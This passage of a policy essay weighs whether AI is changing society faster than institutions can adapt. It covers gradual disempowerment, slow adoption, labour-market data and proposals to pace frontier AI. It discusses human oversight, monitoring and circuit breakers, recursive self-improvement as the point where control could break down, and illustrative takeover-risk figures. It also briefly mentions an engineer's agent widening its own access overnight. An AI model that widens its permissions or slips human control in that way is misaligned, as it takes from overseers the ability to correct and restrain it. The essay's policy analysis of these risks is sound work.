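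For decisive risks, she wants central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble building up across banks. An operator's approval screen can't provide this kind of monitoring because it shows only requests from that operator's own system.

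### Sensible choices that add up

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people still want to repair their institutions but no longer can. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry that institutions would lose their reasons to serve people. Economies, states and cultures now meet human needs fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and the same might become true of a state that lived on taxes from AI companies.

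Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company hands its purchasing to an AI system because the system gets better prices, and a ministry automates its paperwork to save money. Competitors that refuse to do the same fall behind. Firms and young people stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, as the bookkeeping firms did when they stopped taking trainees, so there are fewer skilled people to return to later. Companies can then use their growing AI profits to influence politics and culture, while workers who have lost bargaining power are less able to object.

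All this could happen even during an economic boom, with every AI system doing what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people remain wealthy but steadily lose their say in what the economy produces. In the worse outcome, they can no longer afford land, energy and other necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Speed makes the problem harder because AI may spread faster than regulators can adapt, and because new kinds of propaganda or artificial companionship may reach people before they have learned to be wary of them. The paper compares that wariness to antibodies, which take time to develop. Slowing down would give societies more time to respond, but it wouldn't remove the cause, because companies would still have the same incentives to replace people.

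*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Real oversight would keep some decisions in human hands and keep the economy dependent on some human work, which Kulveit and colleagues think is part of what protects people now. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A firm that kept strict oversight voluntarily could become uncompetitive, and the more a compulsory rule cost, the more reason firms would have to evade it. Countries would face a similar temptation if their rivals had no such rule.

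*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies possible AI disasters, attributes gradual loss of control to many interacting systems rather than a single agent or event. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come downstream, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly analogy, because no modern state has yet managed without its citizens' labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, laws and habits would have time to adapt, and people might keep jobs that they lose in these scenarios.

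### The burden of proof

Conservatives have an older reason to distrust rapid change. In *Society Is Not Software* (2026), Brad Littlejohn of the conservative think tank American Compass describes a senior American government adviser who wanted to let AI spread at its own pace and pass laws against specific harms as they became apparent. The adviser considered this conservative because it relied on experience instead of theory. Littlejohn thought he was treating society as a program that somebody could patch.

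AI companies call their version of this method iterative deployment. They release a model, see what works and what doesn't, and apply the lessons to the next one. This suits an ordinary app, because developers can usually fix or withdraw a bad update. But fixing or withdrawing a harmful product can't restore the school years that children have already spent with it.

Littlejohn draws on Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, and on the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker. Both held that people who want to replace an existing institution must justify the change, because destroying something is easier than restoring it. Littlejohn doesn't think anyone can simply stop AI, but he quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that people often cannot choose the direction of a change but may still be able to choose its speed.

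He therefore welcomes the AI companies' talk of frontier pacing but finds their reasons too narrow. The companies worry about how their models will behave, but he is even less sure how society will respond to those models. A user's approval does not address this concern. She may consent to everything an AI companion does, but her friends and family, who were not asked, also have to live with its effects on her.

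The burden of proof determines which side must make its case, but not how much evidence a government should demand or how long it should wait for it. It also favours known harms over harms people can only guess at, though someone with an incurable disease might reasonably prefer to risk the unknown ones.

### How fast is too fast?

Critics can fairly ask how much change a society can absorb. Without an answer, anyone can point to damage afterwards and say the change was too fast, and no evidence could show that it was slow enough.

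Levy Yeyati's congestion index is a partial answer, because a labour ministry could use it to compare the estimated number of people who will lose their jobs each year with the number it can retrain, before the damage occurs. The result would differ from country to country. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) extends the model to ageing workforces, where displaced workers are less likely to finish retraining and more likely to give up. The same speed of adoption therefore does more harm in an older society, even if its retraining system is just as good.

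O'Connor argues that "too fast" depends on a society's practical and psychological capacity to handle change, which safety nets and training can improve. She cites an American poll in which 60 percent of registered voters thought the use of AI was advancing too fast and 6 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. A poll like this can measure people's unease but not their capacity, since they might be uneasy about a change they could handle or calm about one they couldn't.

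Outside the labour market, the measures are much weaker, which makes it harder to show that change is too fast. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws, but they admit that there is often no outside standard to compare the results with. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other research to find the critical thresholds. She sensibly argues that the complexity of accumulative risk is a reason to build better monitoring, but until that monitoring exists, a government would have trouble defending any particular limit on the speed of change in culture or public trust.

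### Would the argument condemn every fast technology?

Electricity and the internet also spread before laws and customs were ready for them. In 1913 and 1914, Henry Ford reorganised his Highland Park factory around the moving assembly line. As Levy Yeyati recounts, output per worker tripled within eighteen months, but annual staff turnover reached 370 percent and Ford had to more than double wages. Levy Yeyati uses the episode as a warning about rapid restructuring, but a critic could use it to show that even a harsh adjustment can end with better-paid workers and cheaper cars.

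The more careful arguments about speed are not so broad that they would rule out the assembly line. MacAskill and Moorhouse say explicitly that they are not claiming faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. They list longer healthy lives and widespread abundance among its possible benefits, and they advise starting to prepare now. Levy Yeyati's model includes the output a country loses by waiting. In these accounts, speed is a problem when it overloads something that cannot speed up as well, and when the damage is hard to reverse. A new vaccine, for example, can reach most of a country within a year without causing either problem.

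The remaining disagreement is about whether AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that makes its speed a special danger. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so displaced workers could move into more complex work, whereas AI may eventually compete with people across nearly all intellectual work. A bookkeeper who retrained as a paralegal might find AI doing that job too by the time she qualified. If AI instead remains poor at enough kinds of work, she can move into one of those, and much of the case for treating its speed as a special danger no longer holds.

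## The case that society already limits its own speed

The invented bookkeepers took up AI within two years. Real professions have usually taken much longer to absorb a new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the same pattern and transform the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be a major one. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan says many things have to go right before a more capable model becomes a useful part of the economy.

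### From the laboratory to the office

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, which produces new AI methods, such as large language models; innovation, which turns a method into a product; and adoption, in which a person or firm decides to use it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a leap in what models can do may change little outside the laboratory for years.

Product development is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars handle harder roads and collect better data. This took more than two decades because letting cars learn by crashing would hurt people. Companies also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so a model cannot learn it by reading.

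Unreliability is another obstacle. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) describes tests that his team at Princeton University ran on models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy may get the same 70 percent of tasks right every time, so a firm can safely hand it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably on three attempts in ten, so somebody has to check everything. The agent benchmarks his team examined give both kinds of agent the same score.

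Adoption takes time even when a product works. The 2025 essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to hire and train people differently.

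The limits are tighter still where errors can ruin lives. Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A newer tool from Epic, a maker of medical software, was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already detected.

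In his keynote, Narayanan adds a fourth and slowest stage, adaptation, in which people and institutions reorganise their work around the technology. If a century of discoveries arrived in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, many of them could not be used until trials were run, factories built and staff trained.

However, most of these limits apply to people who need AI to be reliable or need someone's permission to use it. A hospital can't rely on a diagnostic tool that often fails, but a fraudster who sends 100,000 emails may do well if one in a thousand works. He also doesn't need to satisfy a regulator or rebuild a factory. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) describes a critic who makes a similar distinction. He finds that AI has so far affected the economy much as a normal technology would, but expects it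 to become dangerous quickly in many fields, including cyberattacks and biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society should strengthen later defences, such as email filters and browser warnings. These already stop many human fraudsters, and companies can improve them to deal with AI-written messages. This may well work for phishing, but protection then depends on how fast the defenders move, since slow adoption doesn't hold the attackers back.

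### Control without approving every step

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control of AI systems, but they consider approval of every action an extreme form of oversight. They argue that it usually removes so much of the benefit of automation that either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person to unusual behavior, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically. They would also give each system only the permissions its task requires, which would have prevented the engineer's agent from widening its own access overnight.

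They expect this kind of control to become a large part of human work. In his keynote, Narayanan compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting. He thinks AI will take over tasks that people can specify precisely, while people handle the hard-to-describe work between those tasks.

This would leave a human bottleneck, which Narayanan calls a good thing in a September 2026 note. He argues that people don't have to approve every task, as long as they can oversee the process at enough points and society invests in helping them understand it. In his view, needing people in the process slows change and also helps them keep control of each system.

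The account depends on companies wanting to keep people there. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide most of that incentive, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was set to shut down. But they admit that competition didn't have this effect on social media, where it is much harder to trace a harm to a particular product. The bookkeepers' case is closer to social media, since every ledger was correct and so no customer had a reason to punish the company that supplied the AI.

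Better control may also weaken the speed limit. If monitoring lets one person supervise ten agents as safely as she once supervised one, the need for human approval slows social change less. The pace then depends more on other obstacles, such as regulation and habit.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor kept their forecast of slow change but became more concerned about one exception. In their original essay, they allowed that AI might improve its own methods without limit, but thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely. They also said the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects on society, because those effects came from deployment.

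In his July keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Even then, he argued, nothing a company could achieve in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. AI might make itself much faster and more efficient, because a computer can check those improvements automatically, but creativity is much harder to test. A new medicine would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients.

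By September, Narayanan was describing full recursive self-improvement as the point where human control could break down. He called it a more important and more practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. This adds significantly to the theory's account of runaway systems but leaves his forecast for society-wide change largely the same.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published the latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation called STABL. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the transformation more than progress in capabilities does. They say that institutions need serious reform, that resilience must become central to managing AI's risks, and that slowing change can provide valuable time. They object to slowing it merely to preserve existing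 arrangements, citing resistance to self-driving cars.

They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In a first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents. This supports the view that open-ended research remains difficult for AI, although Narayanan accepts that models could soon overcome this weakness.

Some bottlenecks may not last, because powerful organisations want to remove them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems among many things that slow deployment, but adds that AI companies have strong incentives to get their systems permitted and adopted. Kapoor and colleagues also want to loosen some limits. For example, they ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could speed up drug testing. If so, patients would benefit sooner, and one limit on the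 speed of change in society would be gone.

The essay has many critics. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it could still be true.

### Can society respond faster too?

The second argument for calm is that AI speeds up the response to danger as well as the danger itself. AI Impacts lists this as an objection to its own argument about speed. The clearest example is in software engineering, where Google has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software, and they have helped it find security flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful AI often puts them at an advantage, because they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attacker finds them. They see similar uses in screening for dangerous DNA sequences and spotting organised propaganda.

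After someone finds a problem, society still has to decide on a remedy, agree to it and carry it out, and AI may speed up some of these steps far more than others. The complaints at the simulated mathematics conference achieved nothing because nobody read them in time.

In the earlier example of a country with 40 uncorrected mistakes, five harmful uses of AI appeared each year and each took eight years to fix. Suppose it takes two years to notice the harm, one to find a remedy, three to agree on a law and two to put it into effect. If AI makes noticing the harm and finding a remedy ten times faster, the total falls only to 5.3 years. If adoption also becomes ten times faster, 50 harmful uses appear each year and the country has 50 × 5.3 = 265 uncorrected mistakes. Without AI's help it would have 400, but to get back to 40 it would have to complete the whole process in less than ten months.

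Society's response can keep up with change only if its slowest step speeds up roughly as much as the change does. AI can help officials draft a law or summarise thousands of public comments. It is less clear how AI could help people with opposing interests agree ten times faster, since part of the delay exists to let them object. The country also needs enough inspectors, judges and teachers to handle more problems at once.

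Warnings also have to be accurate enough to act on. Epic's tool missed most cases of sepsis and also overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A regulator who receives ten times as many warnings may be worse off if she can't tell which ones matter. Even a quick response does little about damage that is already irreversible.

The two arguments for calm are also in some tension. If institutions adopt AI slowly, so will courts, regulators and hospital security teams. Attackers and ambitious companies may have the new tools years before the organisations meant to restrain them. For both arguments to hold, defenders would have to adopt AI faster than most other users. This is plausible for large technology companies that protect their own software, but much less so for a small town's water supplier.

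Governments could help defenders adopt AI first, which is a large part of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. For now, the effort seems uneven. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that there are concrete plans for building more capable AI and aligning it with human values, but little discussion of how to prepare society to absorb it.

### What the figures show so far

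The best regular measure of how many American firms use AI is a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they have used it recently. About 18 percent said yes in November 2025, and 22 percent did in July 2026. The bureau asked the same question both times, so the rise doesn't come from a change in wording. If the rise continued at this rate of half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) both discuss AI's spread through the economy.

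That looks more like the slow spread Narayanan and Kapoor predict than a sudden transformation. But new technologies often spread fastest midway through their adoption, so a straight-line projection could be badly wrong. The figure also shows how widely firms use AI but not how much their work has changed, because it counts every firm that answers yes equally, whether one employee asked a chatbot to polish a letter or the firm handed its entire accounts department to an AI system.

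The signs of disruption are stronger among young workers. In an August 2026 update to their research at Stanford University, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their original 2025 study used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and tried to separate AI's effect from other changes at each firm. The update's title begins with the words *No Widespread Displacement*. The 19 percent gap is relative, so it does not mean that 19 percent of young workers in these jobs were dismissed or unemployed. Firms can produce the same gap by hiring fewer beginners.

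Wu, writing in September 2026, found no spike in graduate unemployment. This finding and the Stanford result can both be true. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 graduates would normally enter exposed jobs, and employers hire 19 percent fewer of them. Then 57 graduates miss out on those jobs. If 50 of those 57 find other work, unemployment among the 1,000 rises by only 0.7 percentage points. The official unemployment rate also leaves out people who return to university or stop looking for work.

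If those 50 people become nurses or electricians, the labour market is adapting fairly well. If most of them take casual jobs while they wait for openings that never come, the unemployment rate understates the damage. Neither finding can settle which is happening, and weak hiring has other causes, including high interest rates and earlier overexpansion by technology companies.

The European Union's AI Act offers evidence about the speed of law. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties had been due to begin six days later. The postponed duties include the human oversight requirement that supporters of approval rules often cite. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than six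 and a half years before the first of these duties will now begin.

The delay is a plausible sign of institutional lag, especially since the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It doesn't prove harm, because older laws on medical devices, employment and discrimination still apply. Some politicians also wanted to reduce the burden on business, so the delay was partly a choice. The same law bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, which suggests that lawmakers can move faster when a harm is specific and almost nobody defends it.

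The postponement also affects the theory of slow adoption, because in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor named the AI Act as one of the rules that slow the spread of AI in high-risk areas. A speed limit that depends on law weakens when legislators postpone the law, and they may be most tempted to do so when competition pushes everyone else to hurry.

### Signs that society is falling behind

A rising adoption rate alone would not show that AI was changing society faster than people could adapt, since they may be adapting just as quickly. Better benchmark scores and higher revenue at AI companies would not show it either. Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are also weak evidence. In every case Narayanan and Kapoor examined, the company was already under financial pressure, and Narayanan argues that blaming AI was more convenient than admitting this.

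A growing backlog would be much better evidence. In the labour market, Levy Yeyati's congestion index would stay above 1 for years. In law, regulators would take longer to deal with known harms, or their rules would be obsolete by the time they took effect. In computer security, attackers would exploit newly discovered flaws sooner, while organisations took just as long to install fixes.

The number of new laws is a poor substitute for these measures. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that regulation has not slowed down. The bills show that politicians had noticed AI, but a government can pass many laws without correcting the most serious harms.

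National averages can also hide a collapse in one occupation. If the bookkeepers' country has 30 million workers, the 24,000 lost bookkeeping jobs are 0.08 percent of all employment. A minister who looked only at national figures would probably never notice that three-fifths of a profession had disappeared.

Narayanan points to several occupations that have survived automation. Cash machines let banks open more branches, so the banks employed more tellers, and the number of radiologists has grown despite predictions that AI would replace them. In both cases, demand for the work grew enough to make up for the labour saved. Bookkeepers lost jobs because demand for their work grew too little.

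Translators are a harder case because Narayanan's accounts of them differ. In July 2026, he said that their employment had stayed more or less stable, although AI had come close to human quality nearly a decade earlier. Yet his 2025 essay with Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Both statements could be accurate if some translators lost work while others found it, or if the number of jobs held steady while freelancers had fewer hours. A labour ministry would need figures for each occupation on employment, hours, pay and new entrants to tell these possibilities apart.

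## The case for limiting the total pace directly

If those figures did show a growing backlog, somebody would have to slow the change or help people cope with it. People who want limits on the overall pace argue that the market won't slow it, because nobody gains by slowing down alone. An AI company that holds back loses customers to its rivals. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by acting selfishly, although all would gain by cooperating. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as saying in early 2026 that they would favour slowing down if others did too.

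### Three things a government could change

A government could slow the improvement of the most capable AI models or the spread of existing ones. It could instead help society adapt, for example through retraining, income support or faster lawmaking.

These measures would affect the bookkeepers differently. Frontier pacing would leave Levy Yeyati's congestion index for their country at 4, because the system that drafts the ledgers already exists. If the government stretched adoption from two years to eight, only 3,000 people a year would lose their jobs, as many as the country can retrain, and the index would fall to 1. Quadrupling the number of retraining places would also lower the index to 1, without delaying adoption. Income support would keep people in the queue out of poverty but wouldn't shorten the queue.

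Frontier pacing could still help the bookkeepers later, because those who had retrained as paralegals would be less likely to find that a newer model could do that job too.

Frontier pacing is the most useful of the three against a runaway system, because it gives overseers more time before they face a more capable system. Slowing the spread would leave fewer systems in use, and so fewer places where an accident could happen, but a company could still build a dangerous model in its own laboratory. Retraining would do nothing to stop a runaway system.

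Society could still change a great deal even if the development of more capable models stopped completely. According to the Census Bureau's July 2026 figures, nearly four in five American firms had not yet started using existing models, and many of the rest could use them for far more of their work.

Amodei has proposed ways to help society adapt to AI, as well as policies for frontier AI. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of the essay, lists wage insurance, tax credits for employers who keep their staff, and long-term income support. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The tax credits would also slow the spread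 of AI a little by making it cheaper to keep workers.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi). They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

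The letter is therefore about how fast frontier models improve, but it doesn't set a limit on that speed or say who would enforce one or when it should begin. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague. The letter mainly addresses the risk of a runaway system, although it also says that society may need more time, and Anthropic endorsed it partly so that society could prepare. Slower frontier development would give society more time to prepare for future models, but not for those already on sale.

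The signatures show that the worry is common among senior people in the industry. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatures are weaker evidence that ordinary employees share the worry. According to a rough count that thezvi quotes, the signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

The vagueness made it easier for people who disagree about the risks to sign. Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who distinguishes weak from strong recursion, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but he signed because he thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thinks the wording obscures too much, since "emerging risks" could mean today's break-ins or human extinction.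 He also doubts that the security measures and oversight mentioned in the letter could restrain a superintelligent system.

### Blocking models above a threshold

In June, Amodei proposed that outside testers examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block an unsafe release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* confined this power to models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warned against giving regulators too much of it. By November, Amodei wanted a broader law that also covered training and internal use. Common Dreams (2026) reports that companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

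Such a threshold ties the pace of capabilities to the pace of safeguards. Suppose a new model is good enough at hacking to disable a power grid. The company might have to show that its filters stop customers from using the model this way and that thieves can't steal it. If this takes a year, progress at the frontier pauses for a year, but there is no delay if the safeguards are ready on time.

The limit caps how dangerous each model may be without adequate safeguards, and a government agency would enforce it with help from independent testers. The limit addresses runaway systems and deliberate misuse. The bookkeepers' system would probably pass every test, since it can't hack anything and its ledgers are correct. The agency would have no reason to ask how many firms planned to use it.

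The weak point is measurement, because a regulator would need real risk figures and nobody knows how to calculate them reliably. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as the best of several options, a legal limit on the risk each company may create, with independent assessors to estimate that risk. Its example assumes that development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this works out at an allowance of roughly 1 percent a month. The paper calls this enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The paper's risk figures are only illustrative.

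Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the same organisation, are more pessimistic about Amodei's version. They argue that case-by-case approval will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Companies would keep taking the same risks, but with government approval.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would permanently outlaw AI above a certain level of capability. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before anyone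 could deploy them.

The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

The sponsors have described where the ban begins in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A prosecutor could argue that the first description already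 covers some products on sale, while the second sets a much higher bar. Both also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

The bill is mainly a response to the danger of a runaway system. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar considered it critical for the bill to target recursive self-improvement. The bill would limit how capable AI could become more than how fast it could spread through society. In Levy Yeyati's model, a ceiling on capability could lower i, the share of jobs AI eventually takes over, while leaving κ, the speed of adoption, unchanged. Any number of firms could adopt an approved model in the same month.

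The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it remained in committee. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump had told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and not restrain it.

### What companies would do with the spare computers

A company that slows its research still owns the computers it used for that research. It would earn more by using them to run existing models for customers (inference) than by leaving them idle.

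The AI Futures Project would make this compulsory. One of its options would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages. A simpler rule, requiring companies to use all their computing power for customers, would amount to a pause.

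Suppose a company now uses 35 percent of its computing power for customers. Even without new data centres, raising the share to 70 percent would double the AI work it could sell. It would probably cut prices to find buyers. The rule would sharply slow frontier AI development, but it would also give every firm considering AI a better reason to adopt it.

How much this would speed up adoption depends on what is holding firms back. Rediff's *Cognizant CEO Warns Of AI Spending Trap* (2026) describes companies complaining that they have used up their annual AI budgets without seeing much improvement in productivity. Lower prices would make those budgets last longer but would not improve productivity. The blogger thezvi, who supports pacing, still expects that moving resources from capabilities to safety would lead to more AI use and more sales, and calls this a "win-win", though someone worried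 about AI's effect on bookkeepers might not welcome more AI use.

Frontier companies also have a commercial reason to promote their existing models. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that Anthropic has launched a joint venture called Ode, which sends its engineers into companies outside the technology industry to increase their use of AI. Anthropic can sincerely support Amodei's calls to slow the frontier while working against a slower pace of change in society.

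The AI Futures Project openly concentrates on existential risk and mentions job losses and social disruption only as further reasons for pacing. A government that shared both concerns would need to combine its compute rule with a measure to address the extra adoption.

### What slowing would cost

Slowing AI delays its benefits. If a future model would find a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 100,000 more deaths. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist looking for treatments, gives the benefits of AI as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause. If a government slows the development of better models, it postpones discoveries that only those models can make. Slowing the spread of existing models withholds help that patients and businesses could have now.

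*The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026), a *Time* magazine article by Ravi Kumar S and two colleagues, rejects a coordinated slowdown. Kumar is chief executive of Cognizant, a large technology services company that installs AI systems for other businesses. Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026) summarises the article. Kumar and his colleagues argue that the future lies in networks of specialised agents, each with a limited role and proper controls, rather than in a single all-powerful system. Kumar says slowing frontier AI development would not make anyone safer and that companies should "advance and control".

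He has a clear financial interest in rapid deployment. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that he told investors that modernising clients' systems, putting agents into their operations and related work were together a multibillion-dollar opportunity. His argument is still reasonable as applied to a runaway system, because an agent that can only match invoices to deliveries is unlikely to take over the internet. But he is also describing how AI would spread through the economy. If every firm followed his advice, each would have well-controlled agents, and bookkeepers would lose their jobs just as quickly.

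Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defends pacing to people who want AI to advance quickly. He adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." A hypothetical example shows how this could be true. One developer makes twelve improvements a year but has a one-in-four chance each year of an accident that halts its work for two years. In the long run it works four years out of six, so it averages eight improvements a year. A more careful developer makes ten a year, has a one-in-twenty chance each year of the same accident, and averages about nine.

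This works only if going slower prevents accidents, and if the accidents are the kind people recover from. People who think society is changing too fast will also find little comfort in it, because if Rao's slogan is right, pacing would bring more technological change in the long run.

Competition with China is the objection American politicians raise most readily. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. It also argues that racing may not protect the lead, since American companies can't yet stop a determined foreign government from stealing their best models. These estimates come from people who favour pacing, and the time China would need is particularly hard to guess.

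Even if they are right, an American slowdown gains roughly a year. Alignment researchers could do a lot in that time, but institutions usually need longer, as the slow progress of the EU's AI Act shows. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years or even decades, which would be enough for laws and schools to change. The United States and China would have to agree to it and find a way to check that neither was cheating.

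### Who would gain from the rules

Strict rules can protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. A company worth a trillion dollars can easily afford a $50 million test, but that expense could put a new competitor out of business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the same complaint against the July letter, and adds that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

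Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI has the opposite worry, that the companies will keep the rules weak. He agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but notes that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying will soon show whether Bullock is right.

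Some limits are easier to abuse than others. A regulator who judges how risky a model is can favour a friendly company, and nobody can prove the bias. A rule about shares of computing power gives officials less discretion. The AI Futures Project admits that such a rule is cruder, because it slows safe and dangerous work alike.

The companies could avoid regulation by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law makes this risky. An agreement between rivals to delay better products can look like a cartel, whatever their motives. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, named antitrust as one of the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. A law that imposed the same pace on everyone would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

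### Few proposals limit the spread itself

Proposals for frontier AI include specific numbers, such as a 60-day wait or a 70 percent share of computing power. No prominent proposal sets comparable numbers for how fast existing AI spreads through the economy. The closest proposals from 2025 and 2026 protect particular jobs, delay particular dismissals or restrict the supply of computers.

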